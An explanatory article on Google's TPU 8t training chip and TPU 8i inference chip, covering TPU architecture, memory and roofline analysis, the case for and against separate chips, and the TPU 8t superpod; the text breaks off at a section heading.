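# Google's eighth-generation TPUs: the TPU 8t training chip and the TPU 8i inference chip

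## What a TPU is and what Google announced in April 2026

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for neural networks. Neural networks spend nearly all their computing time multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A TPU does this very fast but can do little else, so it can't run ordinary software such as a word processor. Google put the first TPUs into its data centres in 2015 and began offering TPUs to cloud customers in 2018. It also uses them to train and run its Gemini language models.

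Google announced its eighth-generation TPUs, a pair of chips, on April 22, 2026, at its Cloud Next conference. TPU 8t is mainly for training, which adjusts a model's parameters (its internal numbers) until the model predicts well. TPU 8i is mainly for inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. In the launch post, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, presented the pair as hardware for AI agents, programs that work through many steps and call a model at each one. Vahdat wrote that both chips would be "generally available later this year", meaning that any cloud customer could then order them on ordinary terms. In April, Google gave customers specifications and a form for requesting more information.

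The "t" and "i" in the names indicate an emphasis on training or inference, but both chips can run either kind of work, according to Vahdat. Google's technical post of the same day, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), assigns pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, to TPU 8t. It assigns TPU 8i both serving users and post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model, often by having it write many answers and scoring them. Post-training suits TPU 8i because writing those answers is inference.

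Google compared both chips with Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, which SiliconANGLE's *Two new TPUs to power the next wave of AI training* (2026) described as a single flagship platform. Google claimed that TPU 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar and that TPU 8i delivers up to 80% more inference performance per dollar. Quartz noted that Google did not compare either chip directly with Nvidia's.

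### How a TPU works

The core of the chip is the matrix unit, a square grid of small circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, the chip first loads a block of the model's parameters into the grid, one per cell, then streams the input data through. Each cell multiplies, adds, and passes its result to the next cell, and finished sums come out at the edge. Engineers call this a systolic array. During the multiplication nothing goes back to memory, whereas a general-purpose processor fetches its operands and stores its result for every calculation. This saves a lot of power because reading a big on-chip memory takes much more power than the arithmetic, as *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explained for the first TPU.

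That chip also shows how a peak performance figure is calculated. Its grid had 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells, and each cell did one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, at 700 million cycles per second. That gives about 92 trillion operations per second, the figure Google published. A peak figure is the speed the chip would reach if every cell had work in every cycle.

Other parts of the chip handle the work that the grid can't do. A vector unit performs operations on lists of numbers, such as the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. A scalar unit runs the program's control flow and calculates memory addresses. Most of the recent TPUs also have SparseCores, small processors that fetch scattered entries from very large tables. Google built them for recommendation systems and now also uses them to help move data between chips.

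Keeping the grid busy is mostly a matter of memory, which comes in layers:

- SRAM sits on the chip itself. It is very fast and very small: 128 MiB on Ironwood.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor in the same package and holds the model's parameters. Ironwood has 192 GB.
- The host, an ordinary CPU server, has its own memory. It prepares input data and collects results over a much slower connection.

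While the grid works on one block, the chip copies the next from HBM into SRAM. If the copying takes longer than the arithmetic, the grid sits idle, and a faster grid would not help. The online textbook How To Scale Your Model, in *How to Think About TPUs*, gives SRAM's speed as roughly 22 times that of HBM, so the few calculations that fit in SRAM largely avoid this limit.

Large models need many chips. In the systems Google uses for training, four TPUs share a tray, and sixteen trays make a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 chips, which fills a rack. Direct links, called the inter-chip interconnect (ICI), connect each chip to its six nearest neighbours, and the rows wrap around into rings, a layout known as a 3D torus. The links between cubes are optical and pass through optical circuit switches, which redirect light from one fibre to another, so Google can replace a broken cube with a spare without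 moving any cables. The connected cubes form a pod. Traffic between pods uses the data-centre network, which is slower than the links within a pod.

### Training, inference and the traffic between chips

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a training step, the model predicts the next token at every position of a text, and the software compares these predictions with the actual tokens. A backward pass through the network then computes the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The software uses them to adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then moves on to the next batch. Because the whole text is known beforehand, the hardware can process all positions at once. Gschwind's *AI: It's All About Inference Now* treats this as central to the difference between training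 and inference. The hardware can use each parameter it reads from memory for thousands of tokens, which keeps the matrix unit busy.

Inference begins the same way, with the model processing the user's prompt in one parallel pass called prefill. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next run, so the model cannot work on the tenth token of an answer before it has chosen the ninth. Each run also has to read the model's parameters from memory again.

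*How To Scale Your Model* gives the example of a 200-billion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter and spread over 32 TPU v4 chips. Each chip holds 12.5 GB of the model and reads its HBM at about 1.23 TB per second, so reading all the parameters once takes about 10 milliseconds. No decoding step can be faster, which limits a single user to roughly 100 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token is about two operations per parameter, which the 32 chips would finish in less than 0.05 milliseconds at peak speed, so the matrix units would be idle for more than 99% of the step. Operators therefore batch requests, decoding for many users in one step so that they share one reading of the parameters.

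Batching helps less with the KV cache, the other data a decoding step has to read. In each layer, a new token draws on two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries the information it contributes. Keys and values for old tokens do not change, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache's size in bytes is two (for key and value) × layers × attention heads that store keys and values × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens. With 80 layers, 8 such heads, 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, *Framing LLM Inference* gives 1.34 GB for a prompt of 4,096 tokens. That is about 0.33 MB per token, and at the same rate a conversation of 128,000 tokens would need about 42 GB. Each user has a separate cache, so a bigger batch has more cache data to store and read.

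When a model spans several chips, the chips have to exchange results. A step in which many chips do this together is called a collective operation, and the type needed depends on how the work is divided. If each group of chips holds the full model and trains on different examples, the groups must add up their gradients and all receive the total, an operation called AllReduce. If the chips hold pieces of the same matrix, they have to combine partial results inside every layer.

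A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model needs a third communication pattern. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router network that picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have a great many parameters while each token uses only a fraction of them. The experts sit on different chips, so each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold their experts, which process them and return the results before the next layer can start. Any chip may have to send data to any other, because which experts a token will need isn't known in advance. AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide* lists AllToAll as the collective for this exchange.

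*Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the time for a large collective around a ring of TPUs as the amount of data divided by the bandwidth of the links, regardless of the number of chips. For a small collective, the fixed delay of each link dominates, typically about one microsecond per hop, so the distance across the network matters a good deal. The boundary between the two is around 45 kB per message on the older TPU v5e. Training mostly moves large blocks, while decoding often moves small ones because it handles one token per user at a time.

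### Number formats and peak figures

A computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits, and neural networks can often use fewer bits. A floating-point format divides the bits into a sign, an exponent, which sets the range of sizes it can represent, and a fraction, which sets the precision. For TPU v2, Google adopted its own 16-bit format, BF16, which has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits, while the standard 16-bit format has 5 and 10. Its engineers had found that range mattered more than precision. FP8 has 8 bits and can represent at most 256 different values, while FP4 has 4 bits and can represent at most 16.

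Halving the bits per number halves the memory a model occupies and the data traffic it causes, and it also shrinks the circuits. Jouppi and colleagues in 2017 cited estimates that multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication. Using fewer bits increases rounding error. To limit it, software gives each group of numbers a shared scaling factor and keeps sensitive steps in a wider format. According to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Google's engineers acknowledged at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that not every function of a model maps to FP4.

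For this reason, a peak FLOPS figure (floating-point operations per second) is useful only if its number format is given. Ironwood peaks at 2,307 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 4,614 trillion in FP8. Its predecessor TPU v5p peaks at 459 trillion in both, because it has no FP8 circuits and only emulates the format.

Google has sometimes compared performance figures measured in different number formats. In *Ironwood* (2025), the company compared its pod's 42.5 exaFLOPS with the 1.7 exaFLOPS of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, and claimed more than 24 times the computing power. El Capitan's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which physical simulations need and a TPU's matrix unit does not do, so the ratio is of little use for comparing the two machines. Comparisons using the April 2026 figures need the same care, because the 121 exaFLOPS that Google gives for its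 largest TPU 8t system are in FP4, which Ironwood does not support natively, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*.

Even in a single format, real workloads run below peak performance. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) reported in *TPU v4* that a large language model trained at about 60% of peak on average, which they presented as a good result.

### From the first TPU to Ironwood

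Google began the TPU project after its engineers calculated in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition networks. They designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months. It was a card that plugged into an existing server, and it did only inference. Jouppi (2025) recalls in *Architectures for the AI Era* that by late 2014 the team had realised that training capacity had become the bottleneck, and it made the second TPU a training chip with its own network.

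| Generation | Year | Main use | Largest pod (chips) | Peak per chip, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 | 2015 | Inference | None | 92 (8-bit integer) |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | Training | 256 | 46 (BF16) |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | Training | 1,024 | 123 (BF16) |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | Training | 4,096 | 275 (BF16) |
| TPU v5e | 2023 | Lower-cost work | 256 | 197 (BF16) |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | Training | 8,960 | 459 (BF16) |
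| TPU v6e (Trillium) | 2024 | Inference | 256 | 918 (BF16) |
| Ironwood | 2025 | Both | 9,216 | 2,307 (BF16), 4,614 (FP8) |

Google introduced the 3D torus and the optical switches with TPU v4. The v5 generation also came in two versions, though Google did not separate them as clearly into training and inference chips as it did in 2026.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that peak performance per pod grew by a factor of 3,600 over those eight years. A factor of two comes from the change in number format, since the paper compares BF16 on TPU v2 with FP8 on Ironwood. With BF16 on both, the increase is about 1,800 times, with 36 times as many chips, each 50 times as fast. HBM bandwidth per chip grew only about tenfold in the same period, from 700 to 7,300 GB per second, so the matrix unit has sped up much more than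 the memory that feeds it.

Nearly every claim about TPU 8 uses Ironwood as the baseline. Google announced Ironwood in April 2025, and the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) dates its general availability to late that year. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 4,614 trillion operations per second in FP8 (about 4.6 petaFLOPS) and 192 GB of HBM, which the chip reads at about 7.37 TB per second. Reading the full memory once at that rate takes 26 milliseconds. Each chip's ICI links carry 1.2 TB per second, counting both directions.

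A full pod has 9,216 chips. Multiplying the per-chip figures by that number gives 42.5 exaFLOPS in FP8, which matches Google's figure, or 21.3 in BF16, and 1.77 petabytes of HBM. The unusual chip count comes to 144 cubes, enough for four training jobs of 2,048 chips each with 16 cubes left over as spares.

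## Why Google made separate chips for training and inference

Google argues that two specialised chips can do the work more cheaply than one chip that compromises between training and inference. It says arithmetic speed usually limits training, while memory and communication between chips usually limit inference. According to Google, AI agents and mixture-of-experts models have widened that difference, and demand is now large enough to pay for two designs.

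### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

The arithmetic intensity of a calculation is the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. A chip has a matching ratio: its peak operations per second divided by the bytes per second its memory can deliver. If a calculation's intensity is below the chip's ratio, data arrives too slowly and the matrix unit waits. If it is above, the matrix unit can run at full speed. The roofline model puts this in one formula:

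speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph, speed rises in a straight line with intensity until it reaches the peak, then stays level, like the outline of a roof. Jouppi and colleagues used the model in their 2023 paper on TPU v4, where they argued that peak speed is a poor guide to real performance. Nvidia's A100 has a peak speed 1.13 times that of TPU v4, but TPU v4 ran two standard benchmarks 1.15 and 1.67 times as fast as the A100 with about the same number of chips.

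The specifications below come mainly from Gupta and Mugazambi and Vahdat, with Ironwood for comparison. Operations per byte is peak speed divided by HBM bandwidth.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Both | Pre-training | Serving, post-training |
| Peak petaFLOPS | 4.6 (FP8) | 12.6 (FP4) | 10.1 (FP4) |
| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7,370 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
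| Peak operations per byte of HBM traffic | 626 | 1,930 | 1,174 |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| ICI bandwidth per chip | 1.2 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s |
| ICI layout | 3D torus | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Largest pod | 9,216 chips | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips |
| Special circuits | SparseCores | SparseCores | Collectives engine |
| Host processor | x86 | Axion (Google's own) | Axion (Google's own) |

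TPU 8t calculates much faster than Ironwood but reads its memory more slowly. TPU 8i's peak computing speed is 20% lower than TPU 8t's, but it has a third more memory and nearly a third more bandwidth. Most of the memory difference comes from the number of HBM stacks. TPU 8t has six and TPU 8i has eight, according to ServeTheHome's report on Google's Hot Chips presentation. That works out to 36 GB per stack on both chips, with almost the same bandwidth per stack.

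Whether a job can reach these ratios depends on how many tokens it processes each time the chip reads the parameters. In FP4 a parameter takes half a byte, and each token needs about two operations per parameter. If the chip uses each parameter it reads for B tokens, it performs 2B operations per half byte, or 4B operations per byte. TPU 8t therefore needs about 480 tokens per reading to keep its matrix unit busy, and TPU 8i needs about 290. Ironwood, with one byte per parameter in FP8, needs about 310. By this measure, the training chip differs from Ironwood much more than the inference chip does.

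Training gets past these thresholds easily. A batch of 8 million tokens spread over 4,000 chips gives each chip 2,000 tokens, or about 8,000 operations per byte. In decoding, B is the number of users who share a step. The roofline formula then gives these upper limits:

| Tokens per reading of the parameters | Operations per byte | TPU 8t, petaFLOPS | TPU 8i, petaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
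| 32 | 128 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 256 | 1,024 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| 387 | 1,548 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 12.6 | 10.1 |

With 32 users, TPU 8i reaches 11% of its peak and TPU 8t reaches 7%, so TPU 8i is about 30% faster despite its lower peak. TPU 8t becomes faster at about 390 tokens. An operator could wait for more requests and run bigger batches, but users would get their answers more slowly. Google's engineers showed the same tradeoff at Hot Chips with a curve on which the cost of inference rises steeply as response time falls.

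These limits are based only on the parameters, and the KV cache makes decoding harder. Each cached number is used for only one user, in one multiplication and one addition for each attention head that uses it. The chip therefore does only a few operations per byte of cache it reads, however many users share the step. The cache also limits how many users fit. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model needs 42 GB of cache for a conversation of 128,000 tokens. In FP4 its parameters take 35 GB, which leaves room for six such conversations on a TPU 8i and four on a TPU 8t, both far below 290. Each chip would need a little over 30 milliseconds to read the parameters and caches, so the TPU 8i would serve 50% more users at about the same speed.

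*FengHuang*, a 2025 proposal for a new memory system, reports that decoding in the language model Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. Prefill resembles training in this respect, so decoding is the part of inference that differs from training.

### How agents and mixture-of-experts models widened the gap

Mixture-of-experts models lower the arithmetic intensity of decoding because the users in a batch no longer share all the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in a layer and picks eight for each token, so an average expert receives one thirty-second of the tokens. To give every expert 290 tokens, a decoding step would need about 9,400 users. An operator can reach that number by pooling users across a large group of chips, but the chips then have to exchange much more data. Training batches contain millions of tokens, so each expert still receives plenty.

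Xiaoyu Ma and David Patterson (2026), both at Google, described this asymmetry in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, three months before the launch. They wrote that MoE lets developers build larger and better models for a modest increase in training cost, but raises the demands of inference on memory and communication. Reasoning models also shift work towards decoding, because they generate a long sequence of intermediate "thoughts" before the answer. They multiply the tokens generated per query, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* points out, and memory bandwidth limits most of the added work.

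Agents make inference delays matter more. An agent that calls a model 50 times in a row, generating 500 tokens each time, spends 250 seconds waiting at 100 tokens per second and 125 seconds at 200. A training run lasts weeks, so the delay for any single token is unimportant.

Training and inference also need different things from the network between chips. According to Ma and Patterson, inference in data centres usually ran on a single chip before large language models, while training needed a supercomputer, so designers built the links for bandwidth. Large models now have to span many chips for inference too, and the small messages sent during decoding depend more on the delay of each link than on its bandwidth. In TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*, Vahdat said that the earlier TPU networks were good at moving large amounts of data, but that agents need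 to get data in the shortest possible time. Google designed Boardfly to shorten the delay by reducing the number of links a message has to cross.

According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. The price of HBM per gigabyte also rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025. Ma and Patterson concluded that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference.

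The argument has limits, some of which come from the same sources. Ma and Patterson say that diffusion models, which produce a whole image or text at once and then refine it in several passes, mainly need more arithmetic. *FengHuang* found that sparser models were pushing even prefill towards the memory limit. A memory-heavy chip is therefore right for decoding with today's language models, but not necessarily for all inference.

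### Unused circuits and the size of the market

Google could have combined TPU 8t's arithmetic capacity with TPU 8i's memory in one large chip. At Hot Chips, its engineers objected that such a chip would have dark silicon, circuits that a given job leaves idle. Idle circuits still take up chip area and part of the power budget, and the customer still pays for them.

The case for separate chips is stronger for some circuits than for others. The SparseCores, which TPU 8i replaces with its collectives engine, took only about 5% of the area and power of TPU v4, so removing them would hardly justify a second design. SRAM takes up more space. A 128 MB block covered 28% of TPU v4i, a Google inference chip from 2020, according to *TPUv4/4i*, a reader's notes on Google's paper about that chip. Manufacturing has improved since, but SRAM has shrunk more slowly than logic, and TPU 8i has 256 MB more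 of it than TPU 8t. On a training chip, that extra SRAM and two more stacks of HBM would add cost and do little for large batches. TPU 8t's extra matrix circuits would likewise be idle during most decoding.

Making separate chips requires enough demand for them. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told Bloomberg two days before the launch that as demand for AI grows, "it now becomes sensible to specialize chips" (Quartz, 2026). Vahdat wrote in the launch post that Google had foreseen the demand for inference several years earlier, and that the rise of agents then led it to specialise. i-SCOOP reports that Vahdat dated the decision to 2024. That fits the two years of development mentioned in Techzine's *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference* (2026), and the two to three years that Google normally takes to design and deploy a TPU.

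If specialisation saves a fraction s of the money Google spends on chips and running them, and the second design costs D, the split saves money overall once that spending exceeds D / s. For example, if the second design cost $500 million and specialisation saved 10%, Google would break even at $5 billion of spending. These figures are hypothetical. Dean's premise is plausible for a company of Google's size, but outsiders can't check the calculation because Google's launch posts give neither the cost of a second design nor the number of chips it plans to build.

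Vahdat told TechTarget that, by the same reasoning, "two chips might become more". In November, Vahdat (2026) announced two additions to the family in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* and counted four new TPU systems in a single year.

### Whether this was the first split

Neither of Google's launch posts describes the separate training and inference chips as a first, but many reports of the launch called them Google's first separation of the two jobs. Quartz (2026) made the strongest claim, that a single chip had handled both jobs in every earlier generation, which is wrong because TPU v1 could only do inference. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* made a weaker claim, that Google was shipping two distinct designs for the first time in TPU history.

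Google had already built separate chips for its fourth generation, TPU v4 for training and TPU v4i for inference. Both used the same manufacturing process and entered service in 2020. In their slides *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support*, Jouppi and Swing (2023) describe TPU v4 as a superset of TPU v4i, with two TPU v4i cores, twice the HBM and a 3D torus interconnect instead of a 2D one.

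Google had a different reason for making TPU v4i, an earlier inference chip. Liquid cooling needs several adjacent racks to be worth its cost, which suits a training supercomputer but not servers spread around the world to be close to users. McLellan (2021) explains in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* that Google therefore wanted an inference chip that air could cool. TPU v4i had a single core, which kept its power low enough, and was in effect half a TPU v4. The two chips had about the same ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth, whereas the ratio for TPU 8t is 1.6 times that for TPU 8i.

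Network World's *Google bets on workload-specific TPUs with 8t and 8i launch* (2026) described the new chips as a return to an older strategy, because the fifth generation also had two chips, v5e and v5p, while the next two generations had one design each.

At Hot Chips, Google's engineers said they had roughly alternated between inference chips and training chips and were now doing both in one year. The alternation was only rough because TPU v2 and v3 were both training chips, and the fourth generation covered both jobs. The labels have also changed. Techzine recalls that Google emphasized inference when it presented Ironwood in 2025, but a year later Jouppi and colleagues listed it among Google's training supercomputers.

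The claim is true in a narrower sense. Google had never before announced a training TPU and an inference TPU together, named each for its job, and offered both to cloud customers. TPU 8i also differs from Google's earlier inference versions, which were scaled-down training systems with fewer chips or a smaller chip, as Ma and Patterson note. It is physically larger than TPU 8t and has more of both kinds of memory.

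Amazon had sold separate chips for training and inference for years before Google launched the TPU 8t and TPU 8i. It announced Inferentia for inference in 2018 and Trainium for training in 2020, and Glitchwire (2026) compared Google's split to that pair. Trainium is an exception to ServeTheHome's remark that other large cloud companies build only inference chips. But Amazon has since moved some way back towards a single chip. In the week of Google's launch, it announced a five-gigawatt data-centre deal with Anthropic, which will train and run its Claude models on Trainium, according to TechTarget.

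### The case for a single chip

A second chip requires another round of design, testing and manufacturing preparation, and more work on software. Google limits this extra work by sharing parts and tools. Gupta and Mugazambi write that the same JAX, PyTorch or Keras code runs on Ironwood and both new chips because Google's XLA compiler handles the differences in layout. The hardware also has much in common. ServeTheHome found the diagrams of both chips very similar to those of earlier TPUs, with only a few training-specific changes in TPU 8t. In the fourth generation, Google was similarly able to develop TPU v4 and v4i at the same time by arranging one core design in two ways.

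Separate fleets are also less flexible. Suppose training and serving each need up to 60,000 chips, but their peaks come at different times and the total never exceeds 100,000. One shared fleet would need 100,000 chips, while two fleets that can't share work would need 120,000. Specialisation would have to reduce the number of chips needed by about a sixth to match the shared fleet.

Google says each fleet can take on the other's work, since both chips can run training and inference. Going by the specifications, a job limited by arithmetic would run on TPU 8i at roughly 80% of its speed on TPU 8t, and a job limited by memory bandwidth would run on TPU 8t at roughly 76% of its speed on TPU 8i. These estimates leave out SRAM and the network, which matter in some cases. For example, the largest TPU 8i pod has 1,152 chips, so it is a poor substitute for a 9,600-chip TPU 8t superpod in a big pre-training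 run. For smaller jobs, though, the slowdown from using the other chip looks tolerable.

That answer weakens the argument for making separate chips. If using the wrong chip loses only about a quarter of the speed, then the right chip gains only about 25% to 32% from its arithmetic and HBM bandwidth. Vahdat writes that specialisation "unlocks significant efficiencies and gains", but the gains in performance per dollar that Google advertises are measured against Ironwood, so they include everything else that changed in a year, such as native FP4. In its launch posts, Google doesn't compare TPU 8t and TPU 8i on the same job, or compare either with a single eighth-generation chip that it might have built instead. The figures therefore show that the new chips are better than Ironwood, but not how much of the improvement came from making two.

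Reinforcement learning, the form of post-training in which a model learns from the scores of its own answers, poses a different difficulty because it combines training and inference. If one kind of chip generated the answers and another did the training, the operator would have to copy the new parameters between them repeatedly.

Google assigns reinforcement learning to TPU 8i, and Futurum Group's *Google Splits Its TPU Line to Enter the Era of Agentic Silicon* also lists it as one of the chip's two targets. A rough calculation supports the choice. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic. But if decoding runs at 10% of peak speed and training at 50%, generation takes more than 60% of the time. A chip that decodes well and trains at four-fifths of TPU 8t's speed is therefore a sensible compromise.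 The case for TPU 8t would be stronger with a method that generated few answers and trained on them many times.

The last objection is that models may change faster than chips. In 2016, recurrent neural networks, which read text word by word, made up 29% of the inference work on Google's TPUs. By 2022, they made up only 2% of the training work on TPU v4. Jouppi and colleagues wrote in the TPU v4 paper that if Google had devoted a lot of hardware to these networks, the effort would have been largely wasted. They wrote that TPU v4 succeeded with language models because its design, which predated the boom in those models, was general and balanced.

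Splitting the line in 2026 is less risky than building a chip around one type of network, because TPU 8i keeps the general-purpose matrix and vector units and differs from TPU 8t mainly in how much memory it has and how its chips connect. Its design does depend on models continuing to generate text one token at a time. If diffusion replaced that method, inference would need more arithmetic and gain less from extra memory bandwidth, and TPU 8t might be the better chip for it. That isn't close to happening. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, made up 74% of Google's internal TPU training work in 2026, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Diffusion models had overtaken the older convolutional networks used for images but were still a small part of the total.

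## The TPU 8t chip and its 9,600-chip superpod

TPU 8t, codenamed Sunfish, does its arithmetic in a single large TensorCore, the block that contains the matrix unit and the vector unit. Ironwood has two TensorCores on separate dies, which software treats as two devices (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*).

According to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*, each of TPU 8t's six HBM stacks is twelve layers high. Ironwood has eight smaller stacks. TPU 8t has 12.5% more memory than Ironwood but 11% less bandwidth. Each stack has its own connection to the processor, so having two fewer stacks reduces total bandwidth even though each new stack is about 18% faster.

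### Inside the chip

The matrix unit is the same kind of grid as in earlier TPUs, but it can now multiply 4-bit numbers directly. Ironwood has no 4-bit circuits and runs FP4 calculations at its FP8 speed, according to xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8*. Gupta and Mugazambi write that native FP4 doubles the matrix unit's throughput. Doubling Ironwood's 4.6 petaFLOPS would give 9.2, but TPU 8t reaches 12.6, so it must also have more cells or a faster clock to account for the remaining factor of about 1.37. Google's launch posts don't explain this additional increase.

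FP4 also makes up for TPU 8t's slower memory. At half a byte per parameter, the chip can read about 13 trillion parameters per second from HBM, compared with 7.4 trillion for Ironwood at one byte each. The SRAM is still 128 MB, but it holds twice as many parameters in FP4 as in FP8, so larger pieces of a model fit on the chip.

The peak figure assumes that the matrices fill the grid. Ironwood's grid is 256 cells wide, and the compiler pads narrower matrices with zeros. Ibarra and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, a language model whose attention calculations use blocks 128 numbers wide and so can use at most half of the grid. If TPU 8t has a grid of the same width or wider, its users will also need to choose model dimensions that suit the grid.

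The grid also cannot skip individual zeros, because its cells pass numbers along in lockstep. The compiler can leave out a block only if every number in it is zero. Some other AI chips have circuits for matrices in which a fixed share of the numbers are zeros, and their makers quote a higher peak speed for that case. According to StorageReview, Google chose not to add such circuits, so the 12.6 petaFLOPS figure is for ordinary, dense matrices.

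A faster matrix unit makes the vector unit more important. Suppose a training step on Ironwood spends 80 milliseconds on matrix multiplication and then 20 on vector work. Making only the matrix part 2.7 times as fast cuts the step from 100 milliseconds to about 50. If the vector work could run at the same time as the matrix work, the step would take about 30 milliseconds. Google resized the vector unit with this overlap in mind. The vector work that should overlap includes softmax, the normalisation steps between layers, and quantisation, which converts numbers to a narrower format. FP4 adds quantisation work because the chip has to scale and round numbers before the matrix unit can use them.

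A model's structure limits how much its matrix and vector operations can overlap, because some matrix operations need the result of a vector operation first. On Ironwood, engineers rearranged one calculation in the language model Qwen3.5 so that its matrix and vector parts no longer had to wait for each other. Ibarra and colleagues report that this raised inference throughput by 2.8% to 4.5%. Although it comes from one model on an older chip, the result gives a rough idea of the gain from a single change of this kind.

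Recommendation models keep a list of numbers (an embedding) for each user or item, in tables that can reach petabytes. The SparseCores fetch scattered entries from these tables. Mixture-of-experts models access data in a similarly scattered way. After the router picks the experts, the chip has to sort the tokens by expert, send them out in groups of unequal size, and put the results back in order. The SparseCores can do this sorting and gathering while the matrix unit does other work.

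The SparseCores can also run collective operations. Gupta and Mugazambi mention the all-gather, in which every chip receives the pieces held by all the others. In tests on Ironwood, moving one collective to the SparseCores and overlapping its stages raised Qwen3.5's throughput by 4% to 14% on prompts of about 8,000 tokens, according to Ibarra and colleagues. For small collectives, handing over the work took more time than it saved, so the software now moves only those above a certain size. These were inference tests, and training tends to use larger blocks of data, which should favour the SparseCores.

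Gupta and Mugazambi also list an "LLM Decoder Engine" among TPU 8t's special features, without describing what it does.

### From tray to superpod

ServeTheHome reported from Hot Chips that a TPU 8t superpod fills 300 racks. That works out to 32 chips per rack, half as many as in an Ironwood rack, or eight trays if each holds the usual four chips. If Google still builds with cubes of 64 chips, each cube now takes up two racks and a superpod contains 150 cubes. Arranged 5 × 5 × 6, the cubes would form a 20 × 20 × 24 torus of 9,600 chips.

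The torus suits training because each kind of communication can use its own axis, and so its own links. In a typical large job described by StorageReview, one axis connects the groups of chips that add up gradients, another connects chips that share a matrix, and the third connects chips that hold successive layers. Data moves around rings between direct neighbours.

TPU 8t has twice Ironwood's ICI bandwidth per chip and, in FP4, 2.7 times its peak arithmetic speed. It therefore has about a quarter less network bandwidth per operation than Ironwood when it calculates in FP4. In FP8, it would have almost 50% more, assuming FP8 runs at half the FP4 speed. A job that runs mostly in FP4 is therefore more likely to wait for the network, unless it also sends its data in a narrower format.

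Inside a cube the wiring is fixed. Each of the six faces has 16 chips, so 96 links leave the cube and run over optical fibre to the optical circuit switches, which steer the light with tiny movable mirrors. To make a ring out of cubes A, B and C, the switches send A's outgoing light to B, B's to C, and C's back to A. The three cubes can stand anywhere in the superpod, because the mirror positions determine which cubes are connected.

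The switches let Google divide a superpod into slices, smaller machines that customers can rent separately. Google's engineers said at Hot Chips that the switches could produce a slice of any size or shape. For example, four jobs of 2,048 chips would use 128 of the 150 cubes and leave 22 for smaller jobs or as spares. The same jobs would leave 16 cubes on Ironwood. Without the switches, each job would need a block of neighbouring racks, and a broken chip in the middle could make the block unusable.

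When a chip fails, the system drops it from the slice and brings in a spare. The job then reloads its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state, and continues from there. Changing the optical links takes milliseconds according to StorageReview, and seconds according to Ibarra and colleagues. The difference matters little for a chip failure, because finding the fault, reloading the checkpoint and repeating the lost work usually take longer.

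The totals for the whole superpod are simple multiplication:

- 9,600 × 12.6 petaFLOPS = 120,960 petaFLOPS, or 121 exaFLOPS in FP4.
- 9,600 × 216 GB = 2,073,600 GB, or about 2.07 petabytes of HBM.

Both match Google's figures. Vahdat describes the memory as "a single, massive pool", which is true in that any chip can get data from any other over the ICI. But a chip reads its own HBM at 6.5 TB per second, while all its ICI links together carry 2.4 TB per second, counting both directions, so programmers still have to place data close to the chip that uses it.

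### The claim of nearly three times Ironwood's performance

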